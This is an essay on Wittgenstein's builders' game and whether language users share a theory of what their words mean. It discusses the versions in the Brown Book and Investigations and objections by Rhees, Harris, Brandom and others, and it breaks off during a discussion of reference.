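# Wittgenstein's builders: can people who use words be said to share our theory of what the words mean?

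## The builders' game and the question it raises

The builders' game is a thought experiment in the philosophy of language. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) imagined a builder who calls out the name of a building stone and an assistant who brings it. Their language has only four words. They use these words correctly, but neither could tell a stranger what "slab" means, because they have no word like "means". After watching them for a morning, the stranger could write down a few rules that give the meaning of each call, and everything the pair did would agree with the rules.

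Philosophers call a full set of such rules for one language a theory of meaning. The onlooker clearly has one, but it is less clear whether the builders share it. They act as though they do, yet they would recognise only the word "slab" in the sentence "'slab' means slab". English speakers are in a milder form of the same position, since most of them use "the" correctly but could not give a rule for it.

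### The two versions of the game

Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian who did most of his philosophical work at Cambridge, came back to the builders more than once. They open the *Brown Book*, which he dictated to Francis Skinner and Alice Ambrose in 1934–35. In *Wittgenstein*, their commentary on the *Investigations*, Baker and Hacker (2005) describe how he went to Norway in August 1936, began to rework the *Brown Book* in German, and gave up by November. He noted in the manuscript that the whole attempt was worthless, and he told the philosopher G. E. Moore in a letter that he found nearly all of it "boring and artificial". He then started again from scratch, and the new manuscript, which also includes the builders, grew into the *Investigations*.

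In the earlier version of the game, in Wittgenstein's *Brown Book*, a man called B passes stones to a builder, A. The site has five kinds of stone (cubes, bricks, slabs, beams and columns), but the language has only four words: "cube", "brick", "slab" and "column". It has no word for a beam. When A calls out one of the words, B brings a stone of a certain shape. Wittgenstein gives no reason for the gap, and it may be a slip, but it is instructive. Anybody who describes the site in English needs five words for the stones where A and B have four, so the describer's language is richer than theirs even before the describer starts to talk about meaning.

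The version in the *Investigations* (§2) is tidier. The stones are blocks, pillars, slabs and beams, and the language has one word for each. B has to pass the stones in the order in which A needs them, so A calls out a word and B brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks the reader to think of this four-word language as complete, though primitive. A few paragraphs later (§6) he supposes that it is the only language of a whole tribe, whose children grow up to build, call out and respond in just this way. Several critics deny that anyone could have so little and still have a language, and it is hard to say whether "Slab!" is a word or a sentence.

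### Augustine's picture of language

Wittgenstein made the language so poor for a particular purpose. The *Investigations* begins with a passage from the *Confessions*, which the Christian bishop and philosopher Augustine wrote around 400. Augustine describes how he learned to talk. His elders would turn towards a thing and make a sound, and from their faces and gestures he gathered that the sound signified the thing. He heard the words repeatedly, in their places in various sentences, and in time he used them to express his own wishes.

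Wittgenstein extracts from this what he calls a picture of the essence of language, in which words name objects and sentences are combinations of names. He finds in this picture the roots of a more theoretical idea, that every word has a meaning, which is the object the word stands for. In *I should have liked to produce a good book*, P. M. S. Hacker distinguishes the picture, which people find natural before they have done any philosophy, from the idea about meanings, which is already a philosophical doctrine.

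The picture suits words like "table" and "bread". To show where it fails, Wittgenstein imagines sending someone to a shop with a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds the colour sample beside "red" in a chart, then recites the number-words up to "five", taking out one apple of that colour at each word. If someone asks what object the word "five" stands for, Wittgenstein answers that no such object came into the story, only how the shopkeeper uses the word.

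Wittgenstein replaces the named object with the notion of "use". In §43 he writes that, for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. A word's use is the part it plays in what people do: when they say it, to whom, and what the hearers go on to do. Robert Hanna, in *From referentialism to human action*, finds in this notion both the role a word has in a language and the way particular speakers apply it on particular occasions. Both matter because speakers can get a word's role wrong, so a record of the noises people happen to make would not yet be an account of use.

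Wittgenstein thinks Augustine's account of language is right for some language simpler than ours, and he offers the builders' language as an example. In the *Brown Book* he compares the account to a description of chess that leaves out the pawns, which is an incomplete description of chess but a complete description of a simpler game. Words also have so few uses in the builders' language that, Wittgenstein thinks, we can see clearly what each one is for (§5), without general talk of "meanings" obscuring it.

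Hanna describes the game as a "living picture" of the view that all words are names, and notes that Wittgenstein had once held this view himself. In his first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, he wrote that the meaning of a name is its object. It is less certain that Augustine held the view. *While Reading Wittgenstein PI §§ 1-19 (1)*, a critical essay on these opening paragraphs, points out that Augustine heard words in their proper places in sentences, which suggests he knew that words differ in kind. Hacker finds most of the quoted passage too close to Wittgenstein's own opinions to serve as a target. He reports that Wittgenstein chose it because he thought a conception must be important if so great a mind held it.

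Hacker also argues that the four-word language doesn't fit what Wittgenstein took from Augustine. Every call is a single word, so there are no combinations of names. Nor is a slab the meaning of "slab". If it were, an anthropologist on the site who saw a slab break could sensibly report that the meaning of "slab" had broken. Both points seem right, but much of the comparison with Augustine survives them. The *Brown Book* claims that Augustine's description of *learning* a language is correct for a simpler one, and the builders' children do learn all the words they will ever have from adults who point to a kind of stone and utter a sound. Each word still goes with one kind of thing, and an onlooker needs little more than that to start writing down what the words mean.

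### How B learned, and what more he could learn

B's teachers trained him without explaining anything. In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein says he means training in the sense in which people train animals, by example, reward and punishment. An important part of the training (§6) is that the teacher points to a stone, draws the child's attention to it and says "slab". Wittgenstein calls this "ostensive teaching", that is, teaching by pointing. He refuses to call it a definition, because a definition answers somebody who wants to know what a thing is called, and this child cannot yet ask. In two further exercises (§7), the teacher points and the child says the word, or the teacher says the word and the child repeats it. Naming therefore happens only in the lessons, while on the building site A gives orders and B carries them out.

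Wittgenstein allows that pointing may teach the child to picture a slab on hearing "slab", and that the picture may even help. But A calls out to get a stone, not to give B images. If B brings the right stone at the call, Wittgenstein asks, does he not understand the call? Pointing alone could not have produced that understanding. If the teachers in a second tribe pointed at the same stones and said the same words, but trained the children to hide the stone at the call, those children would understand "slab" quite differently. Wittgenstein compares this to setting up a brake. A lever is a lever only as part of a mechanism, and connecting a rod to it sets up a brake only if the rest of the mechanism is in place.

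For words, the rest of the mechanism is what he calls a language game. In §7 he applies the term to the games by which children learn their first language, to primitive languages such as the builders', to the naming and repeating exercises, and to the whole that consists of language and the activities into which people weave it. *While Reading Wittgenstein PI §§ 1-19 (1)* criticizes this, with some justice, as a disjointed account of such a central notion. In the last sense, which is the one that matters for the builders, a language game is words together with the activity in which people use them, so it includes the calling, the fetching and the building. The *Brown Book* adds that such games are complete systems of communication, not fragments of a larger language.

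In §8 Wittgenstein extends the builders' four-word language with letters of the alphabet used as numerals, the words "this" and "there" used with a pointing gesture, and a set of colour samples. To order four red slabs for the foot of a wall, A says "d, slab, there" while showing a red sample and pointing to the place.

1. A shows B a red sample while giving the order, and at the word "there" points to the foot of the wall.
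2. B goes to the stock of slabs and begins to recite the alphabet.
3. At "a" B takes a slab of the same red as the sample, and does the same at "b", at "c" and at "d".
4. B stops reciting and carries the four slabs to the place at which A pointed.

At other times A says "this, there", pointing first to a stone and then to a place, and B moves the stone.

The additions are small, but the new signs work differently from "slab". B has to know the letters by heart in a fixed order, which the four-word language did not require. Wittgenstein says in the *Brown Book* that numerals are an entirely different kind of instrument. A teacher points at slabs to teach "slab", but A can later call the word without pointing, whereas pointing is part of using "there". The colour samples are not spoken, though Wittgenstein thinks it least confusing to count them among the tools of the language (§16). We can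 say that "slab" signifies a kind of stone and that "d" signifies a number, but Wittgenstein remarks in §10 that describing the words in the same form does not make their uses any more alike.

The builders of §2 have no way to ask what a thing is called, even in the extended language of §8. The *Brown Book* introduces that question only in its sixth game, after numerals, proper names, pointing words and questions of the form "How many?". In that game, B points to a stone of a new shape and asks "What is this?", and A tells him.

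### The theorist

Now let the onlooker take up a notebook. This person, the theorist, speaks English, watches the builders and writes:

> "slab" means slab.

In the entry "'slab' means slab", the quoted word is the builders' call and the unquoted word is the theorist's own. The entry looks empty only because Wittgenstein gave the builders English words. Had their call been "gog", the entry would have read "'gog' means slab", and a newcomer to the site would have learned something from it. *While Reading Wittgenstein PI §§ 1-19 (1)* warns that using English words can also mislead, because we do not know that the builders' word is ours until we know the whole range of situations in which they use it. Some of the things they call slabs might not be what we call slabs. So the theorist has to justify the entry by observing what B brings and what A accepts.

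With three more entries, for "block", "pillar" and "beam", the theorist has a theory of meaning for the four-word language, a set of explicit statements that gives the meaning of every expression in it. The extended language needs a more elaborate theory that also covers letters, gestures and samples. The philosopher Brian Rabern set out to write such a theory in *A formal semantics for Wittgenstein's builder language* (2018), an abandoned draft.

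Wittgenstein would allow the entry as shorthand, since he grants in §10 that "this word signifies this object" can be an abbreviated description of a word's use. Such a description helps someone who thinks, for instance, that "slab" goes with the stones we call blocks, but who already knows how the builders otherwise use such words. A reader who did not know that A's calls are orders could read all four entries and still not know what to do on hearing "Slab!".

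A theory of this kind also leaves open a question about the people whose words it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates this with an anthropologist who studies the table manners of a distant community. The anthropologist can describe the manners by sorting what people do at table into the community's own categories. Finding out what about these people makes them subject to this system of etiquette rather than another is a separate task. In 1970 the American philosopher David Lewis similarly distinguished describing a language from describing the psychological and social facts that make it the language of a certain population, and he thought that mixing the two leads only to confusion. The theorist's notebook describes the builders' language, and to say that the builders *share* what is in it is to make a further claim about the builders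 themselves.

That claim could be any of the following.

- Their behaviour fits the theory: A calls and B fetches in agreement with it, whether or not the theory's rules play any part in producing what they do.
- They follow its rules, so that the rules guide them and serve them as a standard of correct and incorrect.
- They know the theory tacitly, which is to say that they have knowledge of it that shapes what they do, though they cannot put it into words.
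- They could state the theory, or would accept it if somebody stated it to them.
- Each builder has the same theory as every other, so that A and B share it between themselves as well as with the theorist.

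## Whether four calls can be a whole language

All five of these claims assume that the builders' calls mean something. A sheepdog turns left at one whistle and right at another, but few people would say the dog and the shepherd share a theory of what the whistles mean. If B responds to "Slab!" as the dog responds to a whistle, the theorist has written down a set of signals, and the builders have no meanings to share with anybody. Wittgenstein thought the four calls could be a complete language, and even the only language of a tribe. Many of his readers, including one of his closest friends, have disagreed.

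### Chess without pawns

Whether four calls can be a whole language depends largely on what "complete" means. The *Brown Book* comparison with chess without pawns follows a similar passage in the *Blue Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated the year before. He says there that a treatise on apples is incomplete if it leaves out some kinds of apple, because nature determines how many kinds there are. Nothing comparable determines how many kinds of piece a board game should have or, he thinks, how many words a language should have.

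In §18 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein responds to the objection that the builders' language is incomplete because it consists only of orders. He asks whether our own language is complete, and whether it was complete before it included the symbols of chemistry and the notation of calculus. He compares language to an old city, with a maze of little streets surrounded by regular modern suburbs, and asks how many houses or streets a town needs before it is a town.

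The linguist Roy Harris, in *Wittgenstein on ‘Primitive’ Languages*, calls this answer half-hearted. German speakers could already tell a statement from a question or an order before chemical symbols gave them more to talk about. The builders have no way to mark such differences, so in Harris's view their language does not even consist of orders. He is right that chemistry makes a poor comparison. But his point shows only that the four-word language differs from ours in structure as well as size, which Wittgenstein could accept.

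*Philosophical Investigations 2*, an essay on this part of the book, defends the claim that the language is complete better than §18 does. It treats "complete" as short for "complete relative to a practice". A pack of 31 cards is incomplete for the German game skat, which needs 32. If someone lays down four kinds of card and asks whether the set is complete, nobody can answer without knowing the game. The four-word language is complete relative to building with four kinds of stone. It would become incomplete if A forgot the word "pillar" and still had pillars to build with. By this standard, the *Brown Book* version, which has five kinds of stone but no word for a beam, is incomplete as soon as A needs a beam.

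Harris thinks the whole line of thought rests on a bad inference, that a partial description of something is a complete description of something simpler. The *Shorter Oxford English Dictionary* comes in two volumes, and the first stops at the end of M. Someone who loses the second volume has an incomplete description of English, not a complete description of a simpler English without the words from N to Z. The first volume doesn't fully describe even its own words, because its definitions use words from the second. Likewise, a clockmaker who describes the works of a clock and forgets the hands has not described a simpler kind of clock.

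This refutes the general principle that every partial description is a complete description of something smaller, which the remark about chess comes close to asserting. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the builders' four calls are a whole language. The first volume fails because it might explain "ewe" with "sheep", which is in the other volume. The builders never explain one word by another, so no missing word can leave a call unexplained. We have to check case by case whether a part works without the rest, and the four calls are enough for the builders to build with.

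Wittgenstein's account of how the calls are taught causes him more trouble. Harris objects that if B learned the calls from a teacher, there must have been an earlier language game, the teaching game, which at least one other person could play. If the teacher learned that game through another one, a regress begins, and no game in the series is complete in itself.

The essay *Philosophical Investigations 2* separates training in a language from the use of it. A teacher who names a stone is preparing the pupil to use the language, just as setting out the pieces prepares for a game of chess but is not a move in it. The essay also cites §495, where Wittgenstein says it may not matter to us whether someone has learned a language or has reacted from birth like a person who had. What language B has would then not depend on how he acquired his responses. This seems right about B at work, but it is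 less convincing about the tribe of §6, whose adults have to do the teaching. When they say "slab" to teach a child, they are not asking for a slab, so they already use their four words in two ways, and the description of the language in §2 includes only one of them.

Harris himself avoids the regress by stipulation. He supposes that the game is already running, that nobody knows its history, that the stones have no use except in building, and that A and B have no other language. On these assumptions he accepts the game as complete, then works out what the builders must be able to tell apart to play it.

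### Speaking only on the job

The tribe is easy to make fun of because it is so unlikely, but a thought experiment does not have to be likely. Harris asks whether the tribe has no cooks, farmers, weavers or warriors and, if it does have them, what use the four words would be to them. He adds that peoples with simple tools do not speak correspondingly simple languages, as anthropologists had long pointed out. The best-known objection to the builders does not depend on how unlikely they are.

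Rush Rhees, Wittgenstein's student, friend and literary executor, raised this objection in "Wittgenstein's Builders", published in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society* for 1959–60. He cannot imagine a people who use their words only to give these four orders on the building job and otherwise never speak. He does not object to the small vocabulary.

1. To learn to speak is to learn to tell people things, and a person could make correct sentences without ever doing that.
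2. Telling people things takes some sense of how remarks bear on one another, including remarks made on different occasions.
3. People who spoke only on the job would have no other remarks for their calls to bear on.
4. Such people would therefore not be speaking, and their calls would not be a language.

To support the first premise, Rhees describes a sham conversation in which a teacher and a pupil exchange correct French sentences for practice, but neither tells the other anything. In a real conversation, one can ask whether the speaker means it or is pretending. Rhees thinks this question cannot arise in playing a game, so comparing language with games is misleading. Lars Hertzberg explains in *Rhees on the Unity of Language* that Rhees welcomed the comparison up to a point, because it had stopped philosophers from studying sentences in isolation. But he complained that they now studied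 language games in isolation instead.

Hertzberg adds an argument about training. A child who learns to say "I'm thirsty" has to come to say it unprompted, when she wants a drink, whereas someone who trains a dog to fetch wants it to fetch whether it feels like it or not. B's lessons look much more like the dog's, and Hertzberg thinks an account of language that begins from such lessons leaves out how people come to express themselves in words. This objection applies more to B than to A, who does at least call for a slab because he wants one.

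Rhees denies that the connections in the second premise are logical deductions, and he admits that he finds it very difficult to give a single account of them. David Cockburn gives an example in *Rush Rhees*. Suppose I say that John is not really to blame for what happened, and you agree. I then count on you to treat John accordingly, and to stand by what you said when the subject comes up again. If next week you talk as though we had never discussed it, I may wonder whether we had a conversation at all. But once a waitress has brought the coffee a customer ordered, there may be no further question about whether they understood each other.

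A's calls are more like the coffee order. Cockburn also reports that Rhees distrusted Wittgenstein's comparison of words with tools. A hammer has a definite use because people make hammers for a purpose, but nobody made the words "red" and "untidy" for a purpose in the same way. The builders' "slab" does have a single purpose, so it is a good example for Wittgenstein, but anyone who shares Rhees's doubts will consider it an untypical word.

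Raimond Gaita takes up Rhees's theme in *Language and Conversation* (1990), arguing that language is essentially human because it is essentially connected with the cultures and histories of particular peoples. He thinks analytical philosophers are mistaken when they assume, as they tend to, that these connections matter only to poetry and literature and not to what makes something a language. In a note he cites a remark of Wittgenstein's from 1946 about the disgust we feel at invented words in Esperanto, which are cold and have no associations and yet play at being language. The builders' calls may have even weaker connections to a culture and history than Esperanto does. Christopher Hutton, whom Harris quotes, says that the builders' language seems to lie outside history, because they repeat the same few utterances for ever and have no room to negotiate what they mean.

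The weak point in Rhees's argument seems to be the third premise, since even four words leave some room for one call to bear on another. If B brings a beam and A calls "Slab!" again, the second call corrects what B made of the first. A could also call for slabs he did not need, just to keep B walking, which is at least close to deceit. Wittgenstein doesn't mention this, but nothing in §2 rules it out. The builders cannot come back to any of it later, though, so B cannot ask why A wanted so many slabs or complain about it. If Rhees requires only that remarks bear on one another, the builders can manage a little of that. They have no conversation, but if that is what he requires, his first premise is already close to the claim that they have no language.

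Wittgenstein returned to the question in §99 of *Zettel*, a collection of his remarks published after his death. An objector tells him that he is tacitly assuming that the builders think, and that if they went through the game mechanically, he himself would not call it even a rudimentary language. Wittgenstein concedes that their lives must be like ours in many respects, and that he had said nothing about this. But he insists that their thinking may be rudimentary too, and that we would describe it by describing primitive behaviour. He thus grants Rhees part of what he wants, since the four calls are now a language only because of the life around them, but he does not grant that this life has to include more talk. Norman Malcolm, another of Wittgenstein's pupils and friends, also defended the game against Rhees, in the essay "Language Game (2)".

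The philosopher Audun Øfsti sets a requirement for language that bears more directly on the builders' inability to say what they mean. The essay *Philosophical Investigations 2* reports his view that a complete human language must let its users reflect on it, move in and out of particular games, and describe games they do not play. On this view, A and B do nothing different in principle from a hunter and his dog, and many hunting dogs understand more than four words. For Øfsti, someone who acts in the full human sense makes a move in the game and also has the concept of what he is doing, whereas the builders make moves but have no means of describing them.

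The essay replies from §25 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein rejects the claim that animals do not talk because they do not think. He says they simply do not use language, "if we except the most primitive forms of language", and he counts giving orders and chatting as part of our natural history, along with walking and eating. On this view, a long series of cases connects a cock that calls its hens with a person who tells a story, and the differences between them add up to a difference in kind. The builders would belong near the bottom of the series. The reply shows that Wittgenstein never needed a sharp boundary with the builders on the human side of it, though it does not show that a language like ours can do without Øfsti's second level.

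### No reasons on the building site

The American philosopher Robert Brandom (2018) thinks that there is a sharp boundary between language and other practices, and that the builders' calls are not a language. For him, a practice is linguistic only if some of its moves are assertions, which can serve as reasons for something else and for which others can ask for reasons. In *Articulating Reasons*, he accordingly proposes to explain the meanings of expressions first by the part they play in reasoning. In an example from Pietro Salis's *Does language have a downtown?* (2019), "Felix is a cat" has the content it has partly because "Felix purrs" is a good reason for saying it, and because we may infer from it that Felix is a mammal.

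The builders cannot give "Slab!" as a reason for anything, or offer a reason for it, so Brandom concludes that their practice is vocal but not yet verbal. He even denies that the calls are commands, and notes that Wittgenstein was careful to name them "calls". A command has to specify what the hearer is to do. Brandom argues that nobody can say "Bring a slab" unless they can also say "This is a slab", just as the order "Shut the door" makes sense only among people who can say that the door is shut.

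Brandom accepts that B has a skill. B responds in reliably different ways to different things, which Brandom calls labelling. Labels become descriptions when applying one of them gives a reason for or against applying another. Conditionals come at a further stage. Someone who understands "If the red light is on, then there is a biscuit in the drawer" can consider the sentence without going to look for the biscuit. B can do nothing like this, since he responds to every word he knows by going to fetch a stone.

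One of Brandom's examples shows how unclear a sign can be without such connections. His young son once complained about a notice in a park that showed a silhouette of a Scottish terrier inside a red circle with a slash through it. The boy wanted to know whether it forbade Scotties, dogs, animals or pets. A picture cannot show how general it is meant to be. "Slab!" may have the same problem. If every flat stone on the site is a grey slab, nothing the builders do will show whether the call is for slabs, flat stones or flat grey stones.

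A richer game could pass Rhees's test but fail Brandom's. Suppose the tribe also had words for ordering food, calling in the goats and starting a dance. The calls would then enter into more of their lives, which partly meets Rhees's demand. The game would be no closer to passing Brandom's test, since all these words could still be calls. The extended language of §8 would not pass Brandom's test either, since A can use it to order four red slabs but not to say that a slab is red.

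Wittgenstein compared language to a city with suburbs, and Brandom reads him as saying that it has no centre. Brandom replies that language does have a "downtown", the giving and asking for reasons, on which everything else depends. Salis thinks the two philosophers disagree less than this suggests. Wittgenstein wanted to discredit the idea, which he had held in the *Tractatus*, that the real purpose of language is to represent facts. He did not discuss whether some other activity might be central.

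That reduces the conflict over the city but not the one over the builders. Brandom says his ranking concerns what could in principle count as using a concept and does not come from studying how speakers actually work, so no observation of A and B could overturn it. We have to decide whether a system of signs without assertions is similar enough to our language to be called a language. Brandom's strongest consideration, the one about commands, does not settle this. B can act on "Slab!" correctly or incorrectly without being able to describe a slab, and someone who thinks this is enough to make the call an order has not obviously misunderstood what an order is.

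### Whether the reader can picture them

The American philosopher Warren Goldfarb thinks Wittgenstein wants us to waver between two ways of taking §2, and to draw nothing conclusive from the example. In the first, A and B are people like us who happen to use four special sounds at work. In the second, they are more like cavemen, and the four sounds are all the language they have. Augustine's description of learning to talk sounds harmless when we imagine people like ourselves, but we become uneasy about it when we have to suppose that naming and wishing could go on on their own. Stanley Cavell reacted similarly when he tried to imagine adults with only these words, and found himself picturing them as sluggish and dull-witted.

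Hertzberg also reads the builders example as ironic. Wittgenstein responds to a general claim about language with an example that fits it, and the reader notices how special the example has to be.

The sequel to the critical essay on the opening paragraphs, *Postscript to “While Reading Wittgenstein PI §§ 1-19 (1)”*, rejects both suggestions. The builders come from the *Brown Book*, where they are part of a plain and serious attempt to understand how language works. §2 contains no questions, objections or other signs that Wittgenstein is arguing with anybody. He tells the reader to conceive of the language as complete, which according to the *Postscript* rules out picturing the builders as ordinary people with four special sounds. The *Postscript* also accuses Goldfarb of not taking the tribe of §6 seriously.

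The objection to irony is fair, but the argument from "complete" fails if completeness is relative to a practice. A set of calls can be complete for building even if the men who use it speak German at home. The essay *Philosophical Investigations 2* makes this point about §6, where Wittgenstein says only that we *could* imagine the four words as the whole language of A and B. He would hardly need to add this if "complete" in §2 already meant that. So §2 leaves both of Goldfarb's pictures open, and in §6 Wittgenstein asks for the second. He may have left both open because he thought the difference did not matter at that stage, not because he wanted to unsettle anybody.

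### If the builders had another language

Most of the critics' objections depend on the four calls being the builders' whole language. Suppose that A and B speak English over lunch. Their calls are then just building-site jargon, and B can complain to A about the work, so Rhees's objection no longer applies. They can say "This is a slab", so on Brandom's view "Slab!" can be a command. They can describe their own game, as Øfsti requires, and their teachers could have explained the calls instead of drilling them, so the regress in its special form does not arise. Only the objection from half a dictionary is unaffected, because it concerns what we may infer from an incomplete description, whoever the speakers are.

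One can therefore consistently accept the language of §2 and reject the tribe of §6. But this doesn't settle whether the builders share the theorist's theory. Builders who spoke English could tell a stranger what "slab" means. The question is difficult only for builders who have no words for explaining meaning, and Rhees and Brandom refuse to count those builders' calls as a language.

If Wittgenstein is right about the builders, the theorist can keep all four entries, provided that the notebook also describes the calling and fetching. If Rhees is right, the theorist can still list each call with the stone that B brings, as in a code, but "means" is too strong a word, since nobody on the site tells anybody anything. Brandom allows more than Rhees does, because he accepts that a call makes one response appropriate and others not. The theorist could then write that B is to bring a slab when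 A calls "slab", without crediting the call with any content that could be true or false. Harris would object even to this, because he holds that the builders' cooperation, though rational, has nothing to do with following rules. On his view, the theorist can describe only the distinctions that each man draws and how their actions fit together. Yet Harris also says that if B brings a pillar when A has called for a block, he does as badly as a cook who puts in salt where the recipe says sugar.

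## What the call "Slab!" means

Even if the builders' call has a meaning, the theorist still has to state it in English, and there are two candidates. One is the noun "slab", which names a kind of stone but is not an order. The other is the order "Bring me a slab", which fits what B does, but three of its four words have no counterpart in the builders' language. Wittgenstein discusses this difficulty in §§19–20 of the *Investigations*, where he compares the builders' call with our own shout of "Slab!".

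### A word or a sentence

The discussion began as a note in the *Brown Book*, where the example is a brick. An objector complains that "brick" does not mean in the builders' language what it means in ours. Wittgenstein grants that we use the word in ways the builders do not. But we too sometimes shout "Brick!" to get somebody to bring us one. To insist that A's shout differs in meaning even from this shout of ours, the objector needs some further difference between them. The obvious one is that ours is elliptical, or short for "Bring me a brick", whereas the builders' language has no such sentence for theirs to be short for.

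In §19 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether the call "Slab!" is a word or a sentence. Both answers seem wrong. As a word, it cannot mean what our noun "slab" means, because it is a call, and as a sentence, it cannot be our elliptical sentence "Slab!" He replies that we can call it both, and that "degenerate sentence" might be a good name for it, by analogy with a degenerate hyperbola. The equation x² − y² = 1 describes a hyperbola. Replacing the 1 with 0 gives two crossing straight lines, which mathematicians treat as a limiting case of a hyperbola. Similarly, a sentence with only one part is a limiting case of a sentence.

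The *Brown Book* gives a rough rule for telling words from sentences. A sentence is any complete sign in a language game, and the signs that make it up are words. By this rule "brick!" is a one-word sentence. If A calls "Slab, column, brick!" and B brings all three, Wittgenstein says we might speak of three sentences or of one. If the word order also shows B which stone to bring first, he says we shall call it one sentence of three words. How we count depends on how the signs are used in the game, and in the four-word language every call is a complete order. The builders would therefore have no use for a distinction between words and sentences.

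### Short for what?

Wittgenstein calls the builders' "Slab!" a degenerate sentence, then adds that it is in fact our elliptical sentence. The rest of §19 is an argument about this remark.

1. The objector says that our "Slab!" is only a shortened form of "Bring me a slab", and that the builders have no such sentence.
2. Wittgenstein asks why he should not instead call "Bring me a slab" a lengthening of "Slab!".
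3. The objector answers that anyone who shouts "Slab!" really means "Bring me a slab".
4. Wittgenstein asks how people do this. Do they say the longer sentence to themselves while they shout the shorter one? And if the two sentences mean the same, why not say that a man who says "Slab!" means "Slab!"?
5. The objector protests that what he wants, when he calls, is for the other man to bring him a slab.
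6. Wittgenstein agrees, but asks whether wanting this consists in thinking a different sentence from the one he utters.

The objector's argument goes wrong at the third step. People do sometimes rehearse a longer sentence silently, but a builder who has shouted "Slab!" forty times in a morning has probably not done so each time, and he meant every shout as much as the others. Nor does what he wanted show that he had the longer sentence in mind. We can describe his want with the words "that B should bring him a slab", but we can also describe a thirsty horse's want in words, and the horse has not thought of them.

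In §20 Wittgenstein considers whether, if "Bring me a slab" is only a longer "Slab!", a speaker could mean it as one long word. He thinks we shall be inclined to say that we mean it as four words when we use it in contrast with sentences such as "Hand me a slab", "Bring him a slab" and "Bring two slabs", in which the same words occur in other combinations. In his view, we say that a speaker uses the order in contrast with these other sentences because his language contains the possibility of them, not because he has them all in mind while he speaks or just before or after.

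He illustrates this with a foreigner who has often heard the order "Bring me a slab!" and takes the whole order for one word, corresponding perhaps to the word for a building stone in his own language. When the foreigner gives the order himself, he may pronounce it oddly, and something unusual may or may not go on in his mind, but his mistake need not consist in anything that accompanies the words. We would do better to look for it in what he does next. If he needs a pillar, he will not know which part of the sound to change.

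Finally, Wittgenstein says that "Slab!" counts as elliptical because it is short compared with a particular model in our grammar, not because the speaker leaves out something he thinks. Russians say "stone red" where English speakers say "the stone is red", and Wittgenstein asks whether Russians feel that the "is" is missing or add it in thought.

So our "Slab!" is elliptical because of its relation to the rest of English. The builders' "Slab!" is not short for anything, because their language lacks a longer sentence it could stand for, though A may have the same thing in mind as an English builder. The *Brown Book* draws the general conclusion that we sometimes think of a sign's meaning as the user's state of mind, and sometimes as the part the sign plays in a system of language. Wittgenstein says that the question about four words or one seemed to be about a state of mind, but that the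 idea of meaning he reached in answering it was not.

Wittgenstein does not deny that words have typical feelings attached to them. The psychologist William James wrote of the feelings that go with "and", "if" and "or", and Wittgenstein accepts that a dismissive gesture often goes with "not". But suppose that in some language "but" meant what "not" means in English. We would find this out by looking at how people used the two words, not by comparing the sensations the words produce.

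### Three readings of the passage

Commentators dispute whether Wittgenstein is arguing for anything here. In *But What About This?*, Andrew Lugg (2010) goes through §§19–20 a few sentences at a time and sets out the readings he disagrees with. Baker and Hacker find a definite argument. They hold that the builders' "Slab!" is equivalent to our elliptical sentence because it has the same function in the builders' game as "Bring me a slab!" would have in the corresponding fragment of our language.

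This would suit the theorist, who could translate the call by whatever English sentence does the same job. But the equivalence depends heavily on the phrase "corresponding fragment". On a building site where people only ever fetch stones, "Bring me a slab" and "Slab!" do the same job. In English as a whole, their roles differ slightly, since "Bring me a slab" belongs with "Bring him a slab" and "Bring two slabs". If a sign's meaning is its role in the whole system, the translation is only approximately right, and Baker and Hacker's equivalence holds only for the job the two sentences do on the site.

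Warren Goldfarb reads the passage as an attack on a half-formed idea of a sentence's "full sense". On this idea, "Slab!" expresses its sense incompletely, and "Bring me a slab" spells it out. But nobody could say where the spelling out should stop. "Bring me a slab" does not specify which slab to bring, how soon, or how carefully. An English speaker who found "Slab!" incomplete for leaving out "bring" ought to be just as dissatisfied with the longer sentence. Lugg doubts that Wittgenstein had this target. Wittgenstein never denies that the longer sentence better expresses what the caller wants, and asks only whether wanting it consists in thinking that sentence.

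Anyone who reads the passage this way also has to decide who is speaking, because Wittgenstein separates the speakers' remarks only with dashes. The *Postscript to “While Reading Wittgenstein PI §§ 1-19 (1)”* divides the second part of §19 into nine turns. If two speakers alternate, Wittgenstein himself says that the builders' call is our elliptical sentence, but Goldfarb seems to give this remark to the objector and then have Wittgenstein agree with it. The *Postscript* also faults Elizabeth Anscombe's English translation for dropping three exclamation marks from the passage and adding one. These changes matter because the exclamation mark is often all that distinguishes the call "Slab!" from the word "slab", and the argument is about that distinction.

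Lugg himself thinks Wittgenstein advances no thesis in these sections. Most of Wittgenstein's replies are questions rather than denials. When he says that the builders' call *is* our elliptical sentence, he does not say that the two are equivalent in meaning. He turned the *Brown Book*'s objection about the meaning of "brick" into a question about words and sentences, and Lugg thinks he dropped the reference to meaning deliberately. Early drafts of the long first paragraph of §20 even end with a note that there will be more about this later. Lugg thinks Wittgenstein wants to persuade us that nothing philosophically important follows from the fact that "Slab!" is short for something.

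Merrill Ring's *Bring me a slab!*, a detailed study of the same paragraphs, provides the sharpest contrast. Ring thinks the central problem is how to complete the sentence "'Slab!' is shorthand for 'Bring me a slab!' because …", and that Wittgenstein eventually completes it by appealing to our linguistic practice. As Lugg points out in *Overinterpreting Wittgenstein*, this obliges Ring to treat the opening exchange about words and sentences as "misguided stage-setting", and to say that Wittgenstein could have left out the first paragraph of §20 with little loss. But that paragraph contains the remark about contrasts, which is the most useful part of the discussion for anyone who wants to translate the call.

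Lugg is probably right about what the text literally says. But the *Brown Book* states a conclusion about meaning, and it is hard to believe that Wittgenstein had abandoned it when he kept nearly all the questions that led him to it. The disagreement also matters less to the theorist than to Wittgenstein's commentators. Even Lugg accepts, as a commonplace rather than a thesis, that we call "Bring me a slab" a sentence of four words because of the other sentences in our language. If that is correct, translating the call into English gives it a structure that it lacks when the builders use it.

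### Whether "slab" refers to slabs

If the theorist cannot find the word "bring" in the call, perhaps the other entry is better, and "slab" simply refers to slabs. But several philosophers hold that a word can refer to something only because of the part it plays in whole sentences. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the example of "Kilimanjaro". No doubt some relation holds between speakers, the name and the mountain, but he thought it inconceivable that anyone could explain it without first explaining the name's role in sentences. Michael Dummett held a similar view, and so does Brandom.

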